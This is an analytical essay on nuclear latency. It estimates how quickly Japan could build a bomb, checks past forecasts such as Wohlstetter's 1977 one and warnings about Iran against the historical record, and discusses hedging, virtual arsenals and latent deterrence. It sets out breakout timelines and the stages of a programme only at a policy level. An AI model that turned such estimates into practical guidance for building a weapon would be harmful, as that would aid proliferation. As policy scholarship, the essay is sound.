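The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and Japan has also renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the government followed its own law, parliament would have to change the act before work on a bomb began. Estimators have to decide whether to count the time parliament would spend debating the change, which the six-month figure does not allow for.

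Japan would also need several hundred people willing to do the work. A Russian news agency reported in 2006 that most Japanese nuclear physicists opposed nuclear weapons, though Vaynman thought their views might change if public opinion did. Building a bomb could also end Japan's alliance with the United States, which promises to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In a 2023 survey cited by Albessard, 85 percent of Japanese people wanted to keep this protection, and 67 percent supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament.

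### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Since 1967 Japan's governments have followed three "non-nuclear principles": not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them, or allow them onto Japanese territory. Parliament adopted the principles as national policy in 1971, but they are not legally binding.

In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, declined to confirm that Japan would keep the principles after a review of its security strategy. The next month a senior official in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that its pledge never to possess them had not changed. China raised both episodes in its working paper for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

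Most of the debate concerns American weapons. Takaichi argued in 2024 that the third principle was unrealistic for a country relying on US nuclear protection, and Albessard thinks it is the most likely of the three to change. In a poll that the newspaper *Nikkei* published in December 2025, 46 percent of respondents wanted to keep the three principles and 39 percent wanted to revise the third. Japan could also make an exception to the third principle without revising it. In 2010 the foreign minister said a government might have to allow visits by nuclear-armed US vessels in an emergency, and Takaichi's cabinet has reaffirmed this position.

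Some politicians want to go further and station American nuclear weapons in Japan permanently, with Japan taking part in decisions on their use. In a February 2026 survey, 37 percent of members of parliament's lower house thought Japan should explore this, up 12 points from the previous survey. Takaichi said she did not approve of it.

Her governing coalition has also agreed to look into nuclear-powered submarines. Albessard sees all this as an attempt to strengthen the alliance, and notes that no known government study of a Japanese bomb since 1968 has recommended building one.

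None of these proposals would do much to shorten the time Japan would need to build a bomb. Letting an American submarine into port, for example, would not provide Japan with weapon designers. The debate may make a decision to build a bomb somewhat less unthinkable, but the engineers would still have the same work to do.

### A range for Japan

If Japan uses its existing plutonium, only the device work and the final steps remain. US officials allowed Iran about a year for device work when it had already done some of it. Japan has no known weapons programme since the Second World War, but it has a far stronger industry. One to two years therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for a crude, untested device. The wider range depends on what Japan builds and where it starts:

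| Result | Time from the decision | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A crude device | about 6 months | existing plutonium, with most device work finished in secret beforehand |
| A crude device | 1 to 2 years | existing plutonium, with device work starting at the decision |
| A missile warhead | 2 to 3 years | existing plutonium, a large crash programme and little or no testing |
| A missile warhead | 3 to 5 years | new reactor and purpose-made plutonium |

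All four rows exclude interruptions from political opposition or foreign pressure. The six-month case is the least likely, because there is no public evidence that Japan has done the device work in advance. Five years could be too long even for a government that insists on weapons-grade material, because converting part of Japan's commercial uranium enrichment plant might be quicker than building a reactor.

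## Checking latency against the historical record

The estimates for Iran and Japan are of how long each would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The historical record can help show how long the work took states that tried and, separately, whether states close to a bomb usually go on to build one. An estimate that a state could build a bomb within a year may be right even if the state goes fifty years without trying.

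### Wohlstetter's forecast of 1977

One of the earliest forecasts that can be tested is in *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter and six colleagues. Wohlstetter never held a policymaking post, but he influenced US nuclear strategy for decades, as Zarate and Sokolski recount in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). The book sorted the states without nuclear weapons by how much they already had, according to Sagan:

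- Nine states had an advanced nuclear industry and access to fissile material. They could have a bomb in one year if they converted the material to metal, designed and made the device, and prepared a test, all in parallel.
- Fifteen states had a reactor, but their only potential bomb material was locked in its fuel. They would need four years, mainly to build a reprocessing plant.
- All other states would need at least six years, because they would have to build a reactor as well.

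The table shows what these states did, based on a list of weapons programmes by the political scientist Christopher Way, which Nicholas Miller uses in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Way's list includes states that took important steps towards a bomb, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on weaponization, but not states that merely considered one.

| Time to a bomb, as estimated in 1977 | States | Sought a bomb at some point but have not built one | Built a bomb |
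|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | Taiwan | South Africa |
| 4 years | 15 | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, South Korea | Israel (before 1977), Pakistan |
| 6 years or more | all others without a bomb | Iraq, Libya, Syria | North Korea |

The other seven one-year states never sought a bomb by Way's definition: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Seven of the four-year states also never sought one: Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Sweden and Switzerland had seriously considered it.

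Since 1977, one state from each row has built its first bomb: one of nine in the top row, one of fourteen in the middle row (excluding Israel, which already had the bomb), and one of more than a hundred in the bottom row. States with nuclear facilities were much more likely to arm than the rest of the world, but there are too few cases to draw any conclusion from the difference between the top two rows.

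States that would have needed longer to build a bomb were more likely to seek one. Eight of the fifteen four-year states did so at some point, compared with two of the nine one-year states. A likely reason is that six of the seven one-year states that never tried were allies that the United States had promised to defend. They had advanced nuclear industries but less need for a bomb of their own.

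Only a few cases test the times themselves. South Africa finished its first device in 1979, two years after the book came out. It was ready to test a device without the uranium in 1977, so the delay was in producing the uranium, which Wohlstetter's team thought it could already obtain. Pakistan took much longer than four years. It produced weapons-grade uranium in 1983 and had a bomb that an aircraft could carry in 1986, according to Koch (2014), *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*. The 1986 date is nine years after the forecast and fourteen after Pakistan's decision in 1972. Pakistan also used enrichment, whereas the forecast assumed reprocessing.

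Wohlstetter's team called its time estimates rough approximations based on American experience. Sagan objects that other states might not have American competence or wartime urgency, and that the team assumed the government would be united behind the bomb. The four-year estimate also depends on a state doing all the device work while it builds its reprocessing plant, but a state can't make plutonium metal until the plant has separated some plutonium.

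The forecast may have helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons it warned about. Sagan calls it a "self-denying prophecy" because it contributed to later US nonproliferation policies. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted proposed sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which were on Wohlstetter's lists. Without these policies, more of the 24 states might have built a bomb.

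### Do latent states go on to build bombs?

The rate is higher if we count every state that ever had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Of the 33 such states Fuhrmann identifies, ten (30 percent) built nuclear weapons.

This rate overstates how well latency predicts a bomb, because a state that makes its own fissile material has to become latent before it can build one. The United States and the Soviet Union are among the ten, and they built their plants to make bombs. It is also true by definition that no state stuck at gram quantities ever built a bomb. A fairer test would follow states from the moment they became latent and separate those that already wanted a bomb from those that did not.

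Most latent states seem to have had at least some interest in a bomb. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 latent states, of which ten built weapons and another 17 had weapons programmes at some point. The other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. But the 17 must include Japan, which Way does not count as having sought a bomb, so Whitlark and Mehta evidently define a weapons programme more loosely than Way does.

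They also found, in a statistical analysis, that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity made states more likely to acquire enrichment or reprocessing, while energy consumption and access to energy markets generally did not. In many of McKinney's models, states with a nuclear-armed neighbour were also more likely to become latent. Foreign threats can therefore lead a state both to build enrichment or reprocessing plants and to want a bomb, which makes the plants seem to drive weapons programmes more than they do.

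A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10 of 100 states want a bomb. All ten build enrichment plants, and five succeed in building a bomb. Of the 90 states that don't want one, ten build enrichment plants for their power stations. Five of the 20 latent states then have a bomb, compared with none of the other 80. Latency looks like a strong predictor, yet in this example giving a plant to a state that doesn't want a bomb would not lead it to build one.

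Jo and Gartzke found a strong positive correlation between their seven-point score and the start of a weapons programme. They concluded that the spread of technology had outweighed the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sagan rejects this conclusion because their score mostly measures general industrial capacity. The correlation is still evidence that industrialised states are more likely to start a programme, but it doesn't show that dozens of states could finish one quickly, or that the treaty has failed.

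### Miller's test of nuclear energy programmes

Many people have feared that nuclear power stations would lead states to the bomb by training engineers, producing plutonium in used fuel and providing an excuse to buy sensitive technology. Miller tested this with 6,198 observations, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. For each, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The one-year delay reduces the risk of counting reactors that a country built because it had already decided on a bomb.

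| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| Neither | 0.20% |

Countries with operating reactors were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. When countries with reactors under construction are included, the group was more than twice as likely as the rest to start one, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if reactors had no effect. The percentages imply only 15 programme starts in the dataset, four of them in countries that had or were building a reactor, so the result depends heavily on a few cases. Iran is one of the four, although work on its reactor had stopped when it began its programme.

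Miller then ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of nuclear energy with three sets of controls for factors such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of seeking a bomb in seven models and a higher chance in two, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. In one of the two, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds by 40 percent, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

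He also compared the 17 states that had sought a bomb since 1954. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded (44 percent), as did three of the eight without one (38 percent). This small gap depends on how one classifies North Korea, which had a power reactor under construction for about a year under a deal with the United States. Counting that as an energy programme changes the rates to 50 and 29 percent.

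Miller argues that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch a country's power programme, and sanctions could cut off its fuel. A state determined to build a bomb may do better without a power programme. Iraq, Israel and North Korea made progress towards a bomb in secret without power stations. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead worked on enrichment, and by 1991 it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

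Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his models could easily miss a moderate effect. They are better evidence against the belief that nuclear power strongly encourages weapons programmes. They also don't test latency itself, because most countries with power stations have no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Miller also deliberately left out research reactors. This may be why Koch, who studied decisions in every country since 1939, found that earlier experience with reactors was one of the two strongest influences on starting a weapons programme. The other was having a rival with nuclear weapons.

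### How long it took to produce the material

Once a state has decided, the question becomes one of time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2005 study is the most detailed unclassified history of how long states took to learn enrichment and reprocessing, in Sagan's judgement. It includes programmes that failed or that governments abandoned. Its main results are:

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to a pilot plant | Average time to production |
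|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |
| Gaseous diffusion enrichment | 6 | 5 | not given | 6 years |
| Laser enrichment | 14 | 0 | not given | not given |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |

Success here means producing more than a few grams, and "production" means significant quantities. Gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method that uses huge amounts of electricity, looks quicker than centrifuges and more likely to succeed, but the countries that used it included the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China, all with large state-backed programmes. A country choosing between the two methods today should not expect diffusion to save it eight years.

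After a pilot plant had shown that the technology worked, countries needed on average another six years to reach production with centrifuges and another four with reprocessing. An analyst who expected production to follow soon after the pilot plant would therefore typically have underestimated the remaining time by several years.

In the study, a pilot reprocessing plant took six years on average and a production plant took ten, so Wohlstetter's estimate of four years also looks too short. But Wohlstetter's team had assumed a simple plant and an urgent programme, and some countries in the averages were in no hurry.

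The laboratory concluded that its times were representative of current efforts. Sagan disagrees, partly because the times come from such different countries and periods. Black markets and lessons from earlier programmes could make the work faster today. He also warns against treating the shortest time as a worst case, since it may come from an advanced country that has little in common with the one under study.

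Sagan is right that nobody should forecast a particular country's progress from the average alone, but the study is a useful check on optimistic engineering schedules. For a country with no centrifuge experience, an estimate of two or three years to full production needs a specific reason, such as a supply of working machines and people who have run them.

Governments also change the pace of their nuclear weapons programmes. Pakistan sped up its programme in 1975 and 1977 and slowed it in 1989, according to Koch, who made the first systematic study of such decisions. She found that governments were more likely to speed up a programme if their nuclear agency was independent, and less likely if civilian control over the military was weak. Foreign threats influenced the pace much less than the decision to start. Two states with identical plants could therefore take very different times to build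 a weapon, for reasons that no measure of latency includes.

### From fissile material to a first weapon

Sagan suggested comparing how long states took to get from fissile material to a weapon. The table does this for the ten states that have built one, using commonly cited dates. It counts from the first output of a plant that was meant to supply bombs or could have, and leaves out earlier laboratory samples. Question marks show dates that are uncertain or disputed.

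| State | First fissile material | First weapon or test | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | early 1945 | July 1945 | about 5 months |
| Soviet Union | early 1949 | August 1949 | about 6 months |
| United Kingdom | early 1952 | October 1952 | about 7 months |
| China | January 1964 | October 1964 | 9 months |
| France | 1958 | February 1960 | 1 to 2 years |
| Israel | 1965–66? | 1966–67? | up to 2 years? |
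| South Africa | 1978 | 1979 | 1 to 2 years |
| Pakistan | 1983? | 1986? | about 3 years? |
| India | 1964–65 | May 1974 | 9 to 10 years |
| North Korea | 1989–92? | October 2006 | 14 to 17 years |

Pakistan's date for weapons-grade uranium could be as early as 1982 or as late as 1986. For Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, both dates are estimates. North Korea might have had an untested device years before 2006.

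The middle of the range is between one and two years, but this is a poor estimate of how long device work takes, because the four fastest states had been working on the device for years while they built their plants. For them, the time in the table covers little more than accumulating enough material, making the core and preparing the test. Their times show that these final steps can be quick for a state that has everything else ready. Zhang's estimate of three to five weeks for Iran also assumes that everything else is ready.

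India and North Korea took far longer mainly for political reasons. North Korea's plutonium programme was frozen for eight of those years under its deal with the United States. India had plutonium for years before its leaders chose to test. RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* recalls an announcement by Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, that the country could explode a nuclear weapon in 18 months. Nehru died in May 1964, and India's test came almost exactly ten years later, so as a prediction his figure would have been wrong by at least eight years. But historians usually date the approval of the test device to 1972, and India took about 20 months from then. Nehru's figure was probably a fair estimate of India's latency by the 1970s, partly because of work that Indian scientists had done before the approval.

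The table also leaves out every state that had enough material and never built a bomb. Japan has had separated plutonium for decades, and Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for a bomb by late 2022. Neither would have a number in the last column. A forecaster who applies the typical one to two years to any state with fissile material is assuming that the state will build a bomb.

### Decisions that outsiders can't date

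A proper test of latency would compare the estimated time to build a weapon with the time a state actually took after deciding to build one, but outsiders rarely know when a government decided. For example, Pakistan chose to expand its plutonium production around 2007, and American newspapers reported it in 2009. In *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), Sagan warns that even the lists of which states started and abandoned weapons programmes may be inaccurate or incomplete.

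The result can depend heavily on the starting date. Pakistan took 11 years to produce weapons-grade uranium counting from its decision in 1972, but only six counting from its second decision, in 1977, to speed up. The longer figure includes years of slower work, so it is a better guide to how a programme normally unfolds, while the shorter one is closer to what a government could achieve in a hurry from a more advanced starting point.

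Seven of 18 countries succeeded with centrifuges, but that 39 percent success rate is probably too low an estimate for a new programme in a state that keeps trying. Some of the other 11 countries gave up because they no longer wanted the technology or had found another supplier, and others might have succeeded with more time. An expected time of 14 years is probably too short, because it leaves out the slowest programmes, which never finished.

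### Past warnings about Iran

Officials have warned for more than thirty years that Iran is a few years or a few months from a bomb. The table compares some of these warnings with what followed.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament: able to make a bomb in three to five years | Iran could not yet enrich uranium in 1997 |
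| January 1995 | US and Israeli officials, quoted in *The New York Times*: a bomb in about five years | Iran had no working cascade at Natanz until 2006 |
| December 2007 | US intelligence agencies: probably able to make enough material for a bomb some time between 2010 and 2015 | by early 2015, breakout time was two to three months |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu, as prime minister: close to enough material for a bomb by mid-2013, with only months or weeks left | Iran converted much of its 20 percent uranium to solid form, then stopped enriching to that level in January 2014 under an interim deal |
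| June 2020 | leaked Israeli assessment: a bomb in about two years | Iran had nearly enough 60 percent uranium for one bomb by mid-2022, but no known weapon |
| March 2023 | General Milley: a weapon in several months | no known weapon by December 2026 |

Iran has no known bomb, but most of the six warnings were about what it could do, so it is fairer to judge them by whether Iran had reached the stated position by the date given. The warnings of 1992 and 1995 were badly wrong by that test, since Iran was not close to producing the material by their deadlines. The 2007 assessment passes, because by 2015 Iran could have made enough material within months if it had chosen to.

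The estimates from 2020 and 2023 are harder to judge. Iran's enrichment progressed about as fast as they implied, but Iran isn't known to have tried to finish a weapon, so the parts of the estimates that cover device work remain untested. An estimate of "several months" can also stay correct for years if a state has done most of the work and then stopped. The remaining time changes only when the state resumes work or loses equipment, material or people.

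The Amad Plan is the one real test of how quickly Iran could build weapons, and it was years behind schedule on uranium when Iran halted it. Like Pakistan's record, this suggests that schedules for a first enrichment programme tend to be too short. Iran has gained long experience of enrichment since then, so the same correction shouldn't apply to its breakout time today.

Warnings of an Iranian bomb also prompted sanctions, sabotage, negotiations and eventually air strikes, all of which slowed Iran down. This makes it hard to blame forecasters when the predicted bomb doesn't appear, but it also gives them an excuse for any failed forecast. The 1990s warnings are useful because that excuse mostly doesn't cover them. They failed mostly because Iran's technology was less advanced than officials thought.

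Past mistakes have also included understating the threat. US intelligence missed Iraq's enrichment programme and tended to underestimate Israel's progress in the 1960s. According to Miller, it detected North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1982 but was not convinced until 1989 that the country wanted a bomb. Discounting every new warning because the early ones about Iran were wrong would ignore these cases.

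### What latency predicts

Latency is most useful for identifying states that are unlikely to build a bomb soon. All ten states that built a bomb had first built a plant to make fissile material. A state that has neither a plant nor material, and no one willing to supply them, is very unlikely to have a bomb within two or three years. The list of candidates needs regular updating, though. North Korea was in Wohlstetter's bottom row in 1977 but had enough plutonium for one or two bombs by about 1992.

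Latent states have had a low yearly chance of building a bomb. Of the 23 unarmed states that Wohlstetter's team judged to be one or four years from a bomb, two built one in the next ten years and none has in the nearly forty years since. That is a rate of about one in 500 per state per year. But this is an average over very different states, and it doesn't apply to Iran in 2026, which has far stronger reasons to want a bomb than Belgium or Mexico ever had.

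How much latency matters also depends on how far ahead one is looking. Suppose a state has a 0.5 percent chance each year of deciding to build a bomb, close to Miller's rate for countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, and always succeeds once it decides. If the work takes two years, its chance of having a bomb within ten years is about 3.9 percent. Cutting the work to one year raises this only to 4.4 percent, while doubling the yearly chance instead raises it to 7.7 percent. Over 18 months, however, a state that hasn't already started can build a bomb only if the work takes one year rather than two.

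## Judging whether a latent state will act: hedging and deterrence

A short breakout time is weak evidence that a state has decided to build a bomb, because some governments want only the ability to build one quickly and may be content to stay a few months away for decades. Identifying these governments takes both political and technical knowledge, and Sagan complains that political scientists often neglect the technical side while technical analysts neglect the political side.

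### Why a government might stop short

Staying at the threshold lets leaders satisfy both domestic supporters and opponents of a bomb while they put off the choice, and no treaty forbids it. They may also gain benefits from other states in return for restraint. Levite and Dalton give the example of Sweden, which explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and gained American help with civil nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Taiwan's officials said explicitly early in their programme that their goal was threshold status.

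A state may also stay at the threshold to deter enemies, by warning that it will finish a bomb if anyone attacks it or if a rival gets one. It can then support attacks on its neighbours and count on the same warning to limit retaliation, as Levite and Dalton think Iran did.

Waiting at the threshold has drawbacks, though. Plants and skills need constant upkeep, scientists may push to finish the job, and foreign governments may mistake the pause for the last stage of a weapons programme. Few states have stayed there for long. Some accepted security guarantees instead, while others, such as Pakistan and North Korea, apparently decided that building a bomb would be little worse for them than staying at the threshold.

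### Telling hedging from a weapons programme

The idea of hedging comes from Ariel Levite, later a senior official at Israel's atomic energy commission. In *Never Say Never Again*, he asked why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Part of his answer was that many states were hedging, which he placed between pursuing a bomb and giving up the attempt. He gave the United States most of the credit for their restraint, but warned that some of them might change their minds.

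Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, adds that intelligence agencies and scholars often saw a determination to build a bomb where there was little or none. If he is right, lists of past weapons programmes include some states that were only hedging, and states that really tried to build a bomb succeeded more often than the lists suggest.

Levite and Dalton suggest looking at five areas together: fissile material, weaponization, delivery vehicles, military preparations such as training and command procedures, and political strategy. The IAEA already asks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. They would add three more tests:

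| Test | What the analyst asks | Illustration of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Do the scale and order of the work fit its stated purpose? | Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent without a clear civilian use |
| Cohesion | Do separate activities fit together as a path to a bomb? | enrichment, metalwork and warhead studies advance in step |
| Consistency | Does the programme have the usual features of civil nuclear work? | a supposed power programme pays little attention to safety or liability |

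An analyst identifies what a weapon requires and what the state still lacks. No single sign is enough to show that the state will build one. Casting uranium metal, for example, has few peaceful uses, but a hedging state might do it to make its option to build a weapon more believable.

These tests are better at identifying an ordinary nuclear energy programme than at telling a hedging state from one that is slowly pursuing a weapon. The hedging state and the slow pursuer may have the same plants and the same half-finished work on a device. The difference is that the hedging state's leaders have decided to hold back, and they can reverse that decision or lie about it.

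### Virtual arsenals

In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed replacing nuclear weapons everywhere with latency. The nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Schell argued that this "weaponless deterrence" would still prevent aggression, because anyone planning a war would expect the victim to rearm and retaliate, and that it would reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr developed the idea as "virtual nuclear arsenals". He saw enormous potential in it but accepted that nobody had worked it out well enough to judge it conclusively.

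Critics replied that disarmed states would race to rearm in a crisis. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by Fuhrmann, traces this objection to the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 that a state might start a war to stop its opponent from rearming first. The strategist Herman Kahn and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz also expected the winner of such a race to exploit its lead. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that leaders everywhere would look far enough ahead for Schell's idea to work.

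The length of the lead is easy to calculate:

lead = rival's rearmament time + time the rival takes to notice − first state's rearmament time

If both states need 60 days to rearm and the rival notices after 20 days, the first state has a 20-day lead. If the rival needs 90 days, the lead is 50 days. The lead would still be 20 days if both states could rearm in 10, so quick detection and equal capacity do more for stability than fast rearmament. The rival's plants also have to survive an attack during those 20 days.

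A world of virtual arsenals has never existed, so both sides are arguing from logic alone. But many latent states have coexisted with nuclear-armed ones, and Fuhrmann uses their history to test whether latency deters.

### Three ways to deter without a bomb

Fuhrmann identifies three threats that a state without a bomb can make:

| Mechanism | Threat | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | to build a bomb | Egypt's president Nasser said in 1961 that Egypt would get nuclear weapons if Israel did | the opponent may expect a bomb whatever it does |
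| Deterrence by delayed attack | to build a bomb during a war and then use it | China or North Korea might fear this from Japan | the state may lose the war first |
| Deterrence by doubt | to use a bomb that it might already have | the US commander in the 1991 Gulf War feared that Iraq had one | doubt may provoke an attack |

An enrichment or reprocessing plant can deter an opponent without an explicit threat, because it shortens the wait for a bomb and is too expensive to be a casual bluff. Fuhrmann thinks Argentina and Belgium were about equally close to a bomb in the early 1980s. But only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material, and he finds no sign that other governments worried about Belgium.

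The stakes also have to be high. Nobody would expect Japan to build a bomb because Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace, as they did in 2006. An invasion would be a more believable reason, but a state months from a bomb might not survive long enough to finish it. Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990, aiming to have a bomb by April 1991, but the US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait by the end of February.

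Fuhrmann's last condition is restraint. The state has to convince others that it will not build a bomb if they leave it alone. Otherwise, they gain nothing by holding back. It can do this by accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives. But restraint makes deterrence by doubt harder, because an opponent who trusts the inspectors knows that no bomb exists.

### Does latency bring influence?

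In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) tested how becoming latent affected deadly military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and the number of US troops stationed in a country. He measured preferences by how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He compared the change in voting similarity after one rival acquired enrichment or reprocessing with the change in comparable pairs where neither did.

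Fuhrmann reported in his 2024 talk that the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years when the latent state showed restraint, and 10 to 32 percent less similar when it was racing for a bomb. Restrained latent states also had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were US allies eventually received more American troops.

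The voting result is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the rivals would also have agreed more often if the latent state had been the one to give way. The fall in crises is closer to what a government wants from a deterrent.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, had found almost the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and they tested a range of military and bargaining outcomes.

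Fuhrmann objects that earlier studies, including theirs and one of his own, tested whether latency works instead of when it works. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose that two-thirds of latent states are restrained and gain 10 percent on some measure of influence, while the other third are racing to build a bomb and lose 20 percent. The average effect is zero, even though latency has a large effect on both groups.

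Whitlark and Mehta themselves found that states in danger are more likely to build these plants. Such states would face more threats and sanctions even without the plants, so a simple comparison makes latency look more harmful than it is. Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because a government may build a plant when it expects a rivalry to get worse.

His own method depends on sorting states by their leaders' intentions, which are hard to know. States in milder rivalries may also find restraint easier, so some of the benefit he credits to restraint could come from having less dangerous enemies.

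The two sides disagree less than their main findings suggest. In later work with Eleonora Mattiacci, Whitlark and Mehta found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes were in the open. Fuhrmann expects the benefits of latency to be small and unreliable even in good conditions. Ford, who regards the spread of latency as a serious problem, accepts that states close to building a bomb seem to gain some deterrence. The evidence favours Fuhrmann's view that latency's effect depends on restraint, but it does not support treating latency as a substitute for a bomb.

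### Bargaining with latency

Latent states also use their latency to extract concessions, usually from the United States. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that this works best in a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much, because a state far from a bomb cannot convincingly threaten to build one, and a state very close to one cannot convincingly promise to stop.

Another way to put this is to ask what the United States would gain by giving in:

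value of a concession = chance of a bomb if refused − chance of a bomb if granted

The percentages below are invented to show how the value can rise and then fall:

| State's position | Chance of a bomb if refused | Chance if granted | Value of the concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to make fissile material | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Just able to make it | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Large stock already made | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

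*Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) gives examples from across this range. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee sought new American security commitments in the 1970s by starting a small weapons programme, but he had no means of making fissile material. The United States blocked his purchase of reprocessing technology and refused major changes to the alliance. West Germany, which was building reprocessing capabilities in the 1960s, won a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group but no control over American weapons. Japan delayed joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the United States had agreed to stronger defence commitments and the return of Okinawa.

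North Korea bargained well in 1994, when it could offer to freeze its plutonium programme before producing much. Once it had made large quantities in the 2000s, giving up the plutonium became much less attractive. Iran's leaders had rallied the public and powerful officials behind enrichment, so the supreme leader had to intervene to make the concessions of 2015 acceptable at home. These cases fit Volpe's theory, but he stresses that most attempts to bargain with latency have failed.

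Fuhrmann thinks a state is better off being closer to a bomb, provided it can still reassure others. He and Volpe disagree about how hard reassurance becomes, but they also mostly study different aims. A state can deter an attack by keeping its plants and doing nothing, but it usually has to give something up to win a concession, and this gets harder as the programme grows. Cutting breakout time from a year to a week could therefore strengthen a state's deterrent while weakening its bargaining position.

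### Iran as a test

In 2005 Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, "to dare to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, when its breakout time was under a week, and again in February 2026.

Mehta and Whitlark wrote in 2017 that latency was more likely to damage Iran's economy and security than to help them, and their judgment has held up well. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, similarly concludes that the war seems to show that staying at the threshold is foolish.

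Iran's latency may still have delayed the attack. Levite and Dalton write that Israel's leaders repeatedly put off a strike, and that governments considering one fear that bombing will only delay the target's program and push it into building a bomb. Deterrence by proliferation relies on that fear. Israel attacked after apparently concluding that Iran was moving past the threshold anyway, so holding back no longer seemed useful.

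Two months before the first attack, Fuhrmann (2025) described this weakness in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*. He wrote that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. He thought Iran could still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if its material and centrifuges looked likely to survive a strike. He was right that they would be hard to find and destroy, since inspectors still cannot account for the uranium. Iran was attacked anyway, and was attacked again after eight months of uncertainty about the stock.

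The case also shows why his theory is hard to test. He calls a programme unrestrained if leaders have firmly decided to build a bomb. US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran's leaders had not made that decision, which would make the programme restrained, but Israel believed that Iran was advancing towards a weapon. If the attacker's belief determines whether a programme counts as restrained, a defender of the theory can explain almost any attack afterwards by saying that the attacker saw no restraint. A forecaster would need to know the attacker's belief in advance.

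After the attacks, Iran's leaders might decide that enriching so far was a mistake, or that only a finished bomb would have protected them, as it seems to have protected North Korea. PISM expects some factions to argue that merely regaining threshold status would not deter Israel or the United States. The strikes may therefore have increased the time Iran would need to build a weapon while also making it more likely to decide to build one.

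### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

American allies hedge for a different reason, largely to influence Washington. In January 2023 South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk-yeol, suggested that his country might need its own nuclear weapons, but said it would rely on American protection for now. Volpe reads this as an attempt to get more from the alliance. Levite and Dalton report that by July 2026 many South Korean politicians and some former officials were openly calling for "nuclear latency", by which they meant the ability to build a bomb.

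According to Fuhrmann, South Korea has done only laboratory-scale enrichment and reprocessing, so it cannot yet make enough material for a bomb. He allows that a highly industrialised country without an enrichment or reprocessing plant might build a weapon in under a year if it made this its top priority. That seems optimistic, since by his own figures countries have taken about six years on average just to show that they could do either.

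The United States agreed to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but has not given South Korea the same permission. The public campaign for latency makes permission harder to get because it casts doubt on South Korea's claim that it wants the plants for energy. A South Korean request for a commercial plant would be a more important sign than another speech about nuclear weapons, but even a plant would not show that the government had decided to build a bomb.

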